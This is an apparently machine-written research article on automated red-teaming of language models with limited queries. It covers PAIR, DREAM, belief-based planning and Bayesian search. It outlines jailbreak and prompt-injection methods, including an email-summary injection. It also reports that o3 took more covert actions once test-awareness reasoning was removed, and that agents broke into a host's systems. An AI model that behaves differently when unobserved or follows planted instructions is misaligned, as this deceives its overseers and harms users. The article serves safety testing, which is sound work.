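# Automated red-teaming of AI systems with few queries and partial observation

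## Who tests, what is tested and what a query costs

Red-teaming means attacking a system on behalf of its defenders, so that they learn of a weakness before an enemy does. Attacks on AI systems usually consist of text. A tester looks for messages that make a chatbot produce instructions for a crime, leak private data or carry out an order its user never gave. Automated red-teaming uses a program for this search. The program can write thousands of messages in an afternoon, but it can rarely send them all, and it has almost no information about what happens between a message and the reply. It therefore has to choose each new message carefully, based on little evidence.

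People first red-teamed language models (programs trained to continue text) by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks that people had made on language models at the AI company Anthropic. Earlier that year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had argued in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that hand-written tests cost too much and cover too little. At the AI laboratory DeepMind, they had one language model write questions, a chatbot answer them, and a trained classifier flag the offensive answers. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writer for each offensive reply. The rate rose above 40%, but the questions became repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible".

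Half a million queries is a reasonable number for a laboratory testing its own chatbot. For almost anyone else it is out of reach.

### One round of the search

Nearly every automated red-teaming search has three roles. The target is the AI system under test. The tester is the automated agent that chooses queries and sends them to the target. The judge decides whether the target's reply counts as a failure, and may be a person, a classifier or another language model.

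The target is usually a system that combines a model with other parts, such as input filters, databases and software tools. Drawing on Microsoft's tests of commercial systems, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that an attack developed against the model alone may fail against the product, and that a tester who ignores the other parts will miss weaknesses in them.

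PAIR, a method introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), shows the basic round in its simplest form. It aims to find a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is a reply sampled at random from the target's distribution of possible replies to P. The tester, itself a language model, proposes P, the target returns R, and the judge scores the pair 0 or 1. If the score is 0, the prompt, reply and score go back to the tester, which writes a new prompt. The rounds repeat until a prompt succeeds or the allowance runs out.

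Suppose a tester has the harmless goal of getting an assistant to approve a wrong sum. The tester submits the sum and asks the assistant to check it. The assistant corrects it, and the judge scores 0. The tester reads the correction and tries again, this time presenting the user as an accountant who is sure of the answer. If the assistant now agrees, the judge scores 1 and the search ends. The tester keeps the whole record of the exchange, but in PAIR the target receives each prompt in a new conversation. By contrast, the program used by Perez and colleagues generated its half-million questions without using any replies.

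Later methods have superseded PAIR. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists successors that reuse skills learned on earlier requests, and other later methods plan several turns ahead or train the tester itself. Running the search has also become more automated. In May 2026, Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* described an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that took an operator's goals in plain language, picked the attacks, ran them and scored the results. It launched 674 attacks on one of Meta's open models in about three hours. A full assessment would take days, and a person still has to decide which findings matter.

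### What counts as a failure

The most familiar failure is forbidden content, where the target writes something its developer meant it to refuse. Testers call a prompt that causes this a jailbreak. They usually take their goals from a fixed list, such as the 100 requests that Chao and colleagues used. The judge has to assess what each reply means, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

In prompt injection, the target follows instructions from someone it should not obey. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user and puts a malicious link in the summary. The tester controls a document that the target will read, and may never prompt the target directly. Judging can be easier than with forbidden content, because a program can check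 whether the link appeared.

Unwanted behaviour can occur without a forbidden request or planted text. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) lists flattering, biased and insecure output among the failures that innocent prompts can trigger. For this reason, Microsoft's team plays ordinary users as well as attackers. Deception is especially hard to detect because a false reply can look exactly like an honest one. The target may also behave better when it appears to recognise that it is being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), from Apollo Research, a company that tests new models for deception, describes an experiment on OpenAI's model o3. When the researchers removed passages about being tested from the model's written reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. The experiment required editing the model's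 reasoning, which ordinary users cannot do.

### Levels of access

What a tester can learn from one query depends on what comes back.

| What the tester receives | What it adds | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations: the numbers a model learned in training, and the internal values it computes on the way to a reply | The tester can calculate which change to an input would push the reply in a given direction, and can look for signs of deception inside the model | The developer's own teams; outsiders rarely |
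| Output probabilities: how likely the model was to choose each next word | The tester sees how close the target came to a different reply | The developer; contracted evaluators under some agreements; others where the provider's interface returns them |
| The full text of the reply | The tester sees what the target said, and often why it refused | Contracted evaluators, sometimes with the model's written reasoning; outside researchers |
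| A bare refusal or block | The tester learns that something stopped the query, but not which part of the target did so | Outside researchers and other users of a public product, when a filter steps in |

The bottom two rows both count as black-box access, meaning the tester sees only outputs, though a paragraph of explanation gives the tester far more information than an error message. The vocabulary for the middle of the range is unsettled. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use "grey-box" for limited views into the model, such as output probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the same word for the access of a company that deploys someone else's model and holds its logs and hidden instructions but not its weights. In *Developing a Framework for Secure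 Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, RUSI, a British defence think tank, asks developers and evaluators to agree on one set of terms.

Testers under contract do not necessarily get greater access to a system. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators often get only black-box access, and only briefly. For example, evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while the European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded black-box access as the highest level that any external tester of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a developer's internal teams unless the developer can show that the evaluators do not need it.

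Extra queries can make up for some missing access to a model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the auditor's size, its number of queries and how much of the model it could see. Extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the model's internals in measuring how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. But in detecting lies by four language models, being able to read one hidden layer (a stage of the model's internal computation) rather than none made the crucial difference, and extra queries helped only a little. The auditors learned from examples with known answers, which a tester looking for an unknown failure does not have, so queries may well be a poorer substitute for access in red-teaming.

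### Why queries run out

The query budget is the maximum number of queries, attempts or tokens the tester may use. It can be zero. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days but, according to Goyal and colleagues, could not query the main model involved.

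Money is often the least restrictive limit on plain-text testing. *AutoRISE* (2026), an automated search for attack strategies, estimated from list prices that each success cost $0.07 in one run and $0.29 in another. Most of that paid for judging, because three judge models read every exchange in full. The run with the lower cost per success cost more per cycle, because targets write longer answers when they comply than when they refuse. Whole audits cost far more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts even its lowest level of assurance at roughly $300,000 to $600,000, though this estimate is very uncertain. Most of that presumably pays for people.

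Providers also set limits. He and colleagues point to quotas, rate limits and abuse detection, and repeated hostile queries can get an account suspended. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy among its reasons for a ban. It reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but that figure covers every cause and doesn't show how many accounts belonged to testers. A 2025 Anthropic help page linked warnings to the amount of violating behaviour across a customer's entire account. Under such a rule, a query can bring an account closer to a warning even when the target refuses it and the reply costs almost nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that developers give auditors an interface with permissive rate limits.

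Agents make each trial slower and more expensive because they act through tools over many steps, so a single instruction can set off a long run before the tester learns anything. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of security agents, caps the money each run may spend, aborts any run that exceeds the cap and counts it as failed. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) saves effort by first checking what the target can do. The tester sends at most one light probe for each capability the target lacks. The tester also stops work on a type of failure after confirming one instance, which leaves the frequency of that failure unknown.

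Human review is the last bottleneck, and cheaper models do little to ease it. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that evaluating one record may require generating an input, running the model and having a person judge the output. It proposes that the model's owner carry out most of the evaluations while an auditor checks a much smaller number.

### Queries, attempts, conversations and tokens

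Reports measure the size of a search in different units, and the same search can look small in one and large in another. A query is one message to the target and the reply it gets. An attempt is one try at a goal and may take several queries. In a conversation, the target's later replies depend on earlier ones. Tokens are the words and word fragments that models read and write, and providers usually charge by the token.

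He and colleagues count every independently generated reply from the target. Refusals, blocked replies and warm-up queries count towards the budget, and a batch of ten replies counts as ten. They record calls to the tester's own model and to auxiliary judges separately. Their count suits comparisons between methods because anyone can observe it from outside, but as they acknowledge, it leaves out token use and price, and their protocol does not yet cover multi-turn conversations. *Securing the AI Agent* counts dialogue exchanges instead. Dreadnode's figure of 674 counts attacks, and at least one of the attack types runs over several turns, so the number of queries must have been higher.

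The size of PAIR's budget depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. For each goal, Chao and colleagues ran up to 30 parallel attempts of up to three queries each, so the budget was 90 queries rather than the twenty in the paper's title. Because the target remembered nothing between queries, this was also a budget of 90 single-turn conversations. Replies were capped at 150 tokens, so the target could write at most 13,500 tokens per goal.

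The twenty in the title refers to the number of queries a successful search often needed. On average, a success took 10 queries against Vicuna, an open model, 23.7 against GPT-4 and 56 against Llama-2, another open model. These averages exclude goals on which the search failed. Against Llama-2, it succeeded on only four of the 100 goals. If the other 96 each used all 90 queries, the search used almost 8,900 queries in total, or about 2,200 per success. The same calculation for Vicuna, where the search succeeded on 88 goals, gives about 22 queries per success.

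## What the tester cannot see

How much a reply reveals depends on the system that produced it. That system may be only a language model responding to the text so far, or it may also include instructions, filters and stored notes that the tester never reads. Among researchers who treat red-teaming as a mathematical planning problem, some take the conversation to be a complete description of the situation, while others assume that part of the target is always hidden. Both groups use models from operations research that are much older than chatbots.

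### States, observations and beliefs

A Markov decision process describes an agent that acts repeatedly in a world that responds partly by chance. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in
- A, the set of actions the agent can take
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s
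- R(s, a), the reward the agent can expect at once for taking action a in state s

The next state depends only on the current state and action, so knowing the earlier history doesn't help predict it. The agent always knows which state it is in, but may not know what its action will lead to. It looks for a policy, a rule that maps what it knows to its next action, with the highest expected total reward. If the process never ends, a discount factor shrinks later rewards so that the total stays finite. A search with a query budget ends, so it needs no discount factor. If the first success earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns anything, the expected total reward is the probability of succeeding within the budget.

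In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent no longer knows the state. The model adds a set of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a robot in an office building where the corridors look much alike. The robot's position is the state, and its sensor readings are the observations. Planners of network penetration tests have used the same model for computers whose software they cannot inspect.

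Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every possible state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [ Σₛ T(s, a, s′) × b(s) ] ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum in square brackets is a prediction that shifts the old probabilities to the states the action probably led to. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. Pr(o | a, b) is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

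Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts with a probability of one third on each of those three and tries to move east. It goes east with probability 0.9 and west otherwise, but stays where it is if the row ends in that direction. After the move, the predicted probabilities are 0.067 for the first square, 0.3 for the second, 0.333 for the goal and 0.3 for the fourth. If the robot then doesn't see the goal, it can rule out the third square. Dividing the other three probabilities by their sum gives 0.1 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. A tester can learn from a refusal in the same way that the robot learns from not seeing the goal.

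A correctly computed belief contains everything in the past that helps predict the future, so a planner can throw away its log and keep only the belief. Treating the belief as the state turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process, but a very large one, because even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, note that exact planning is PSPACE-hard over a limited number of steps, which means no efficient general method is known. Over an unlimited number of steps it is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Practical planners therefore compute approximate solutions instead.

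### The argument that nothing is hidden

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, model red-teaming without any hidden state. The state is the conversation so far, and an action is the tester's next message. The next state is the conversation with that message and the target's reply appended. Its probability is the product of the probabilities that the target gives to each token of the reply, given all the text before it. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) likewise assumes the attacker can observe the full state. *Value Probes* (2026), which estimates how promising a conversation is, even includes the system prompt (the instructions that an operator places before the conversation) in the known state.

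The argument for this choice is that the tester has seen everything that could change from one reply to the next, so the conversation is the state. A language model computes its reply from its weights, which stay the same throughout the conversation, and the text it receives. The tester wrote part of that text and received the rest from the model.

A Markov decision process allows for chance, so the target's partly random replies are no objection to using one. The tester's inability to read the weights is no objection either, because full observability requires only that an agent know which state it is in, not what its actions will do. A gambler at a slot machine can see the whole machine and still has to learn the odds by playing. Reinforcement learning was developed for problems like this, and Belaire and colleagues use it to train their tester.

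But learning the odds takes many plays, and a tester with few queries doesn't have them. In PAIR every prompt opens a new conversation, so if the conversation were the whole state, every prompt would start from the same state, and a fixed policy would choose each one in the same way, however often earlier prompts had failed. PAIR does better because its tester learns about the target from the record of earlier failures. So even if every premise of the argument is true, a tester with few queries still has something to estimate that it cannot see.

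### What lies outside the conversation

The premises are often false for deployed products. The most obvious problem is hidden instructions, which the model reads but an outside tester never sees. If the instructions stay the same, the tester can treat the model and its instructions as one system with unknown reply probabilities, and the conversation is again a complete state for that system. This no longer works if the operator inserts different instructions for different users or adds details from a customer's account. *Value Probes* can treat the system prompt as known because it is part of the test scenario, but someone testing a finished product from outside can't see the prompt.

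A filter can also be part of the machine, provided that it never changes and reads only the visible conversation. Even then, when a query is blocked, the tester cannot tell whether the filter stopped it before the model read it or discarded a reply in which the model complied. In some designs the discarded reply could remain in the text that the model reads on the next turn, so the tester would no longer see the whole conversation.

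Filters that count an account's violations cause more trouble for the tester. If a target became stricter as violations rose, two identical conversations could get different replies, depending on the account's history. The tester's own queries would change this hidden state, so each test would affect later ones.

Some assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next. A tester that logs all its conversations can guess much of what is in the notes, but it can't see which details the assistant kept. The tester can avoid this problem by opening a fresh account, but it then tests an assistant without the notes that a long-term user's assistant would have.

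Retrieved documents add text written by people outside the conversation, who can change it at any time. This matters most in tests for prompt injection. If a planted instruction has no effect, the assistant may have read it and ignored it, or it may never have opened the document. Only the first case is evidence that the assistant resists planted instructions, and a tester that sees just the final reply may be unable to tell which happened.

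Unannounced updates violate the assumption that the weights are fixed. A provider can replace the model, retrain a filter or send part of its traffic to a new version without changing the product's name. This is unlikely to affect a ten-minute conversation, but in a two-week search, the early replies may no longer reflect how the current target behaves.

Full observability is therefore a reasonable assumption for a developer, or a researcher with a private copy of a model, who tests the model alone with known instructions, but a poor one for outsiders who test a product. In theory it can still hold for outsiders, because the complete record of queries and replies across every conversation is always enough to plan with. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that the belief is a function of that record and the starting probabilities, so a policy that reads the whole record has at least as much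 information as one that reads the belief. But to predict the next reply from the record, the tester still has to make assumptions about the hidden parts, and those assumptions amount to a belief.

### Hidden things that change and hidden things that do not

The tester cannot see the system prompt or a hidden count of past violations. If the operator leaves the system prompt unchanged, the tester only has to work it out once, and everything it learns about the prompt stays true. The count changes during a search, so the tester has to keep track of it, because an estimate from an hour ago may be wrong.

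In the formula for the belief, fixed and changing hidden properties differ in T. If the property never changes, every state leads back to itself with probability 1. The prediction step then leaves the belief as it was, and only the correction step changes it, so skipping prediction is harmless. Skipping it for a property that does change gives wrong beliefs. Chattopadhayay and Halder warn against dropping the prediction step altogether, which an earlier version of their paper did by mistake.

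When a property of the target is unknown but fixed, the tester faces a learning problem. With thousands of queries, the tester can measure how often each attack works without modelling hidden states. Measurements from ten queries would be almost worthless, so it needs to bring in knowledge from elsewhere. One way is to treat the property as a hidden state that never changes, which turns the learning problem into a POMDP. The tester lists the property's possible values, gives each a starting probability based on experience with other targets, and updates these probabilities after every reply.

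In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) model jailbreaking as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The hidden state contains the models' parameters and configuration, and the harmful datasets used in the tests. Parameters and configuration don't normally change during a search, so most of this state is better described as fixed and unknown. Although they use a POMDP, they don't compute a belief, meaning an explicit estimate of the hidden state. They train a small neural network that receives an encoding of the current prompt template, its own previous action, the step number and a flag for the end of the episode.

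*RvB* (2026) describes a game in which one team attacks a system and another repairs it after each round. The attackers can see the state of the repaired system, but not how the defenders choose their repairs. To predict what the next version will look like, they have to form a belief about the defenders.

A tester that uses beliefs saves queries, but it needs a list of possible targets and the probability of each observation under each of them. Kaelbling and colleagues assume "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", and nobody outside the provider has one for a commercial chatbot. If the real target matches nothing on the list, the probabilities will still add up to 1, and the tester may become very confident in whichever wrong possibility fits best.

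Many automated testers give a language model the log of the search and ask it for the next message, without computing a belief about the target's properties. Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that this is unreliable. Suppose that a target with fixed properties refuses one harmless question and answers another. The order of the two replies doesn't affect the belief, but it changes the log and so can change the language model's next message. They also say that language models settle on one explanation too early, sometimes after a single informative reply. They propose a separate program that computes the belief and shows the language model only the resulting probabilities.

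They compared this with six other methods on a standard two-door puzzle and a simulated red-team task, and report higher rewards, better-calibrated beliefs and more consistent decisions on both. But the program had the correct probabilities for both problems from the start. The experiments support using a good model of the target if one exists, but they don't show how a tester would get one.

### When a probe is worth a query

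A small example with invented numbers shows how a belief can guide a search, and when collecting information uses too many queries. The target is equally likely to be type A or type B, which could be two versions of a product's safeguards, and its type stays the same throughout the search. The tester can make attempt X or Y, or send a harmless probe, such as an innocent question on a sensitive subject that an overcautious target would refuse.

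| Event | If the target is A | If the target is B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt X succeeds | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Attempt Y succeeds | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| The target refuses the probe | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Repeated queries are independent once the type is fixed, and the search ends at the first success.

One harmless question makes the tester fairly sure which type it faces. The target refuses the probe with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45, and the probability of B is then (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 0.45 = 0.89. The target answers with probability 0.55, and the probability of A is then (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 0.55 = 0.82.

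With a budget of three queries and no probe, the best plan is to make attempt X twice and attempt Y once. All three attempts fail with probability 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.466 on A and 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.768 on B. The average is 0.617, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.383.

If the tester probes first, it has two attempts left. After an answer, it should make attempt X twice, which succeeds with probability 0.424. After a refusal, it should make attempt Y twice, which succeeds with probability 0.331. Weighting these by how often each case occurs gives 0.55 × 0.424 + 0.45 × 0.331 = 0.382. The probe therefore lowers the tester's chance of success very slightly, even though it raises the tester's confidence from 50% to more than 80%.

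With six queries, the best plan without a probe is three attempts of each kind, which succeeds with probability 0.612. If the tester probes first, it has five attempts left. After an answer, five attempts at X succeed with probability 0.698, and after a refusal, five attempts at Y succeed with probability 0.623. The weighted average is 0.664, so the probe now adds about five percentage points.

| Query budget | Best plan without a probe | Probe first, then the best attempts |
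|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.276 | 0.220 |
| 3 | 0.383 | 0.382 |
| 4 | 0.472 | 0.504 |
| 5 | 0.544 | 0.595 |
| 6 | 0.612 | 0.664 |

The probe always uses one query, but what it reveals improves every attempt that follows. With a budget of two there is only one such attempt, and with a budget of six there are five. The probe is therefore worthwhile only when enough of the budget remains to use what it reveals. Kaelbling and colleagues make the general point that an agent on its last step should usually choose differently from one with many steps left. A tester that always begins with the same diagnostic questions, or never asks any, ignores this.

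More information is not always better, even when the tester has more queries. If it uses two of its six queries on the probe, its chance of success falls to 0.615, and nearly all of the gain disappears. The quality of the probe also matters. A probe that always revealed the type would be worth using even with three queries, because it would raise the chance of success to 0.435.

The tester also learns when following the plan without a probe. If attempt X fails, the probability of A drops from 0.50 to 0.42, and attempt Y becomes very slightly the better choice for the next query. In a POMDP, any action may both earn a reward and reveal something, so there is no separate class of actions for gathering information, and a failed attack can be a fairly good probe.

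All of this depends on the target staying the same type. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the provider switches versions after each query. A belief of 0.89 in B then falls to 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.81 before the next query. This is the prediction step. If the provider instead chose a version at random for each query, a refusal would reveal nothing about the next reply. The probe would waste a query, and the best plan would be to repeat attempt X, which would succeed within three queries with probability 0.407. The tester could see the same refusal in all three cases, but how it should respond depends on how long it expects the hidden property to last.

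### DREAM, a tester that collects facts

Real agents have far more than two possible hidden states. *DREAM* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a POMDP to test AI agents that work with databases, files and other tools in simulated environments. The hidden state consists of hidden files, the agent's internal logic and its security configuration. The tester has a library of 1,986 prepared attack steps covering 349 environments. Some steps gather information, some alter the environment to make a later step possible, and most are direct attempts to cause harm.

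A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, plans the attack one step at a time. It narrows the library to 20 to 30 candidates and picks the one with the highest value. The value combines a score for the step's past success and impact, the share of the facts it needs that the tester already has, and a bonus for progress such as reaching a new environment. The success and impact scores come from large-scale benchmarking before the search begins. A tester with few queries would have to rely on someone else's benchmarking.

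What Lu and colleagues call a belief is a growing store of facts. After a successful step, a language model reads the reply, picks out items such as user names, file paths and credentials, and adds them to the store. The update is

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ ∪ Kₜ₊₁

where Kₜ₊₁ is the set of newly found facts. This lets the tester combine what it learns in different places. A customer number from one system can fill a gap in an attack on another, which a tester that treated each system separately would miss.

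A fact is either in the store or not, so the store cannot represent an 89% chance that the target is type B. It is therefore not a belief in Kaelbling and colleagues' sense. The update rule also cannot remove a fact that is out of date. In the paper's theoretical section, the tester's uncertainty, measured as entropy, falls with each observation. But entropy is calculated from probabilities, and the store has none, so that part of the theory doesn't describe the program that ran.

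The algorithm's handling of failure is a bigger weakness. When a step fails, the algorithm leaves the store unchanged, goes back to an earlier point and tries something else. It avoids the dead end but learns nothing about why the step failed. In the example above, a failed attempt at X was evidence for type B, which this algorithm would ignore. In one of the paper's own cases, the tester succeeded twice in a system for remote workers and then failed eight times to move on to other systems. Those systems required face scans or fingerprints, and the tester had only employee numbers. A tester that kept probabilities could have given up on that whole group after the first few failures.

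The main experiment ran 100 chains of attack steps against each of 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The paper's appendix defines the attack success rate as the share of individual steps that succeeded, including steps on branches that the search later abandoned. This rate was 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43% for Grok-4, 62% for GPT-5, and between 67% and 83% for the other nine models. The paper's summary states that over 68% of long chains got past the defences, but the 12 rates, which average 67.5%, don't show what share of complete chains worked.

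Lu and colleagues also found that longer chains did more damage. The average severity score rose from about 1.5 for one step to more than 10 for five. Part of this increase arises because the score adds up the rewards from every step, so five steps worth 1.5 each would reach 7.5 before discounting. The comparison also favours long chains because the one-step group includes searches that failed at the start, whereas a chain that falls short of its planned length counts only up to its last successful step. Long chains may well be more dangerous than their separate steps, but the experiment probably exaggerates the difference.

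In a further test, the team changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's hidden system prompt to tell it to refuse harmful requests, and the attack success rate rose from 76% to 83%. They suggest that the influence of the instructions fades as the conversation grows. The difference may also be due to chance. Three runs against Gemini 2.5 Flash without the new instructions gave rates between 75% and 77%, but three runs against Qwen3-235B ranged from 76% to 83% with no change to the target.

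The experiments give little evidence of how much the store of facts contributed. Lu and colleagues replaced the planner with other language models and found that stronger planners produced more severe chains. They did not run the same planner without the store, or with a store that also recorded inferences about the target from each failure.

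## Inferring a weakness from few replies

A tester with twenty queries has only twenty replies from which to infer what it cannot see. How much it can infer depends on how much each reply reveals, which varies with the kind of reply and with luck.

### How much one reply reveals

Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers. The mutual information I(Z; T) between an observation Z and a hidden property T is the average number of bits by which seeing Z reduces the uncertainty about T. In the earlier example, the target was equally likely to be type A or type B, so the tester lacked one bit. The harmless probe supplies 0.40 bits on average, attempt X 0.12 and attempt Y 0.04.

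A yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit, and only when both answers are equally likely. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, learning whether an attempt worked yields at most 0.08 bits, because the tester could nearly always have guessed the outcome. A whole-number score from 0 to 10 could carry up to 3.5 bits. A text reply can carry far more, though much of it relates only to the question asked and not to the safeguards.

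Red-teaming scores usually come from a judge that reads the target's reply, so they contain no information about the target that the reply lacks. They are useful because a search program can compare numbers more easily than paragraphs, and because a score can show which of two failed attempts came closer, which a yes-or-no verdict cannot. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 rate the danger of each reply from 0 to 1 and used the ratings to steer three standard programs for improving prompts. The average rating for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, rose from 0.09 to 0.79. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, reports an automated search that succeeded with only one bit of information per query.

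Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turn bits into a minimum number of queries. Suppose the hidden property has K equally likely values, and the tester wants to name the right one with an error probability of at most ε. If no query reveals more than I bits, the number of queries N must satisfy

N ≥ [(1 − ε) × log₂ K − 1] ÷ I

With 1,024 possible configurations and an allowed error of 10%, the numerator is 8, so the tester needs at least 20 queries at 0.4 bits each, or 200 at 0.04 bits each. Kaneko and Baldwin also give a simpler bound, log₂(1/ε) ÷ I, which they apply even to properties with only two values. It cannot be right for those properties. One reply that reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit and leaves no error, but under the simpler bound the tester would need almost seven queries for an error of 1%.

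Their experiments don't depend on that formula. They attacked seven models and varied how much of the output the tester could see. According to their summary, attacks took about a thousand queries with the answer text alone, about a hundred with output probabilities as well, and a few dozen with the model's full written reasoning. The body of the paper reports a smaller reduction, roughly tenfold when the tester could see both the probabilities and the reasoning. Two of the three tasks required reconstructing a hidden text almost word for word, so these counts don't reliably predict how many queries an ordinary jailbreak search would take. The comparison between methods is more useful. For methods that adapted their queries to earlier replies, doubling the information per reply roughly halved the number of queries. Methods that only paraphrased a starting prompt gained almost nothing from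 richer replies, because they didn't use the replies.

### Which safeguard refused

Even when a refusal doesn't show which safeguard was responsible, the tester can estimate the probabilities. Suppose a query has to pass an input filter, then the model's own training, then a filter on the output. If the query reaches them, they stop it with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. It gets through all three with probability 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14, so it fails with probability 0.86. If the product shows the same message every time, this is all the tester can conclude from a refusal:

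| What stopped the query | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The input filter | 0.3 ÷ 0.86 | 0.35 |
| The model | (0.7 × 0.6) ÷ 0.86 | 0.49 |
| The output filter | (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5) ÷ 0.86 | 0.16 |

The tester learns nothing about the model when the input filter blocks a prompt, but a block by the output filter means the tester has found a weakness in the model that the filter covered. A tester that attributed every refusal to the model would be wrong about half the time.

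The wording of a refusal helps to identify its source if the model writes its own refusals and the filters return a fixed message. A fixed message then rules out the model and doubles the probability that the output filter was responsible, to 0.32. But some products may use fixed wording for everything, and the reason a model gives for refusing may not be the real one. Sending the same query again adds little, because either filter would produce the same message. A harmless probe that only one of the safeguards is likely to stop can help to tell them apart, but it uses up a query.

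### One reply and a failure probability

Language models generate their replies partly at random, so a query that draws a refusal once may draw a failure the next time. The tester wants to know the failure probability p, the share of replies that would be failures if it sent the same query endlessly. One reply reveals very little about p. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, then after one refusal p lies between 0.01 and 0.84 with 95% probability. After one failure, it lies between 0.16 and 0.99.

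Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much replies vary. Four small open models each replied to 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the choice of words is). A language model acting as judge labeled each reply as a refusal, partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely next word, 5% to 12% did, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

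For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply agreed with the verdict from many replies 92.5% of the time, largely because the model refused most of these requests every time. The errors occur on borderline requests, where a tester is most likely to find a weakness. Of 112 requests involving copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies to each request had the same label.

Averages can hide these borderline cases. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) collected five replies to each of 5,694 prompts from the open model Qwen 2.5 7B, then 150 replies to each in a separate run. The overall failure rate barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in the first run, 16.0% failed at least once in the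 150-reply run. For Google's Gemma 3n E4B, the figure was 3.8%. Such results are expected, since a prompt with a 2% failure probability has a 90% chance of producing five safe replies. Some of the new failures may also be the judge's mistakes, since a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in a thousand would have a 14% chance of flagging at least one of 150.

Much rarer failures matter once a product has many users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one harmful output a day on average. The paper estimates such small probabilities with importance sampling, which draws replies from a second model that misbehaves more often and weights each reply by the target's probability of writing it divided by the second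 model's. A tester who sees only text cannot compute these weights, because they require the target's output probabilities.

A tester with a small query budget therefore cannot repeat every query many times. It can do better if the reply to one query also counts as evidence about others.

### Bayesian red teaming

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, introduced this idea to the red-teaming of language models. They fit a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts how the target would respond to queries not yet sent, and use it to decide which queries are worth sending. The procedure has five steps:

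1. Collect a large pool of candidate messages, from existing dialogues or from a language model.
2. Send a random sample to the target, and have a classifier score each exchange from −1 to 1. A score above 0 counts as a failure.
3. Fit the surrogate to all the scores so far.
4. Rate the unsent messages by expected improvement, with a penalty for resembling failures already found.
5. Send a varied batch of the highest-rated messages, add their scores to the record and return to step 3.

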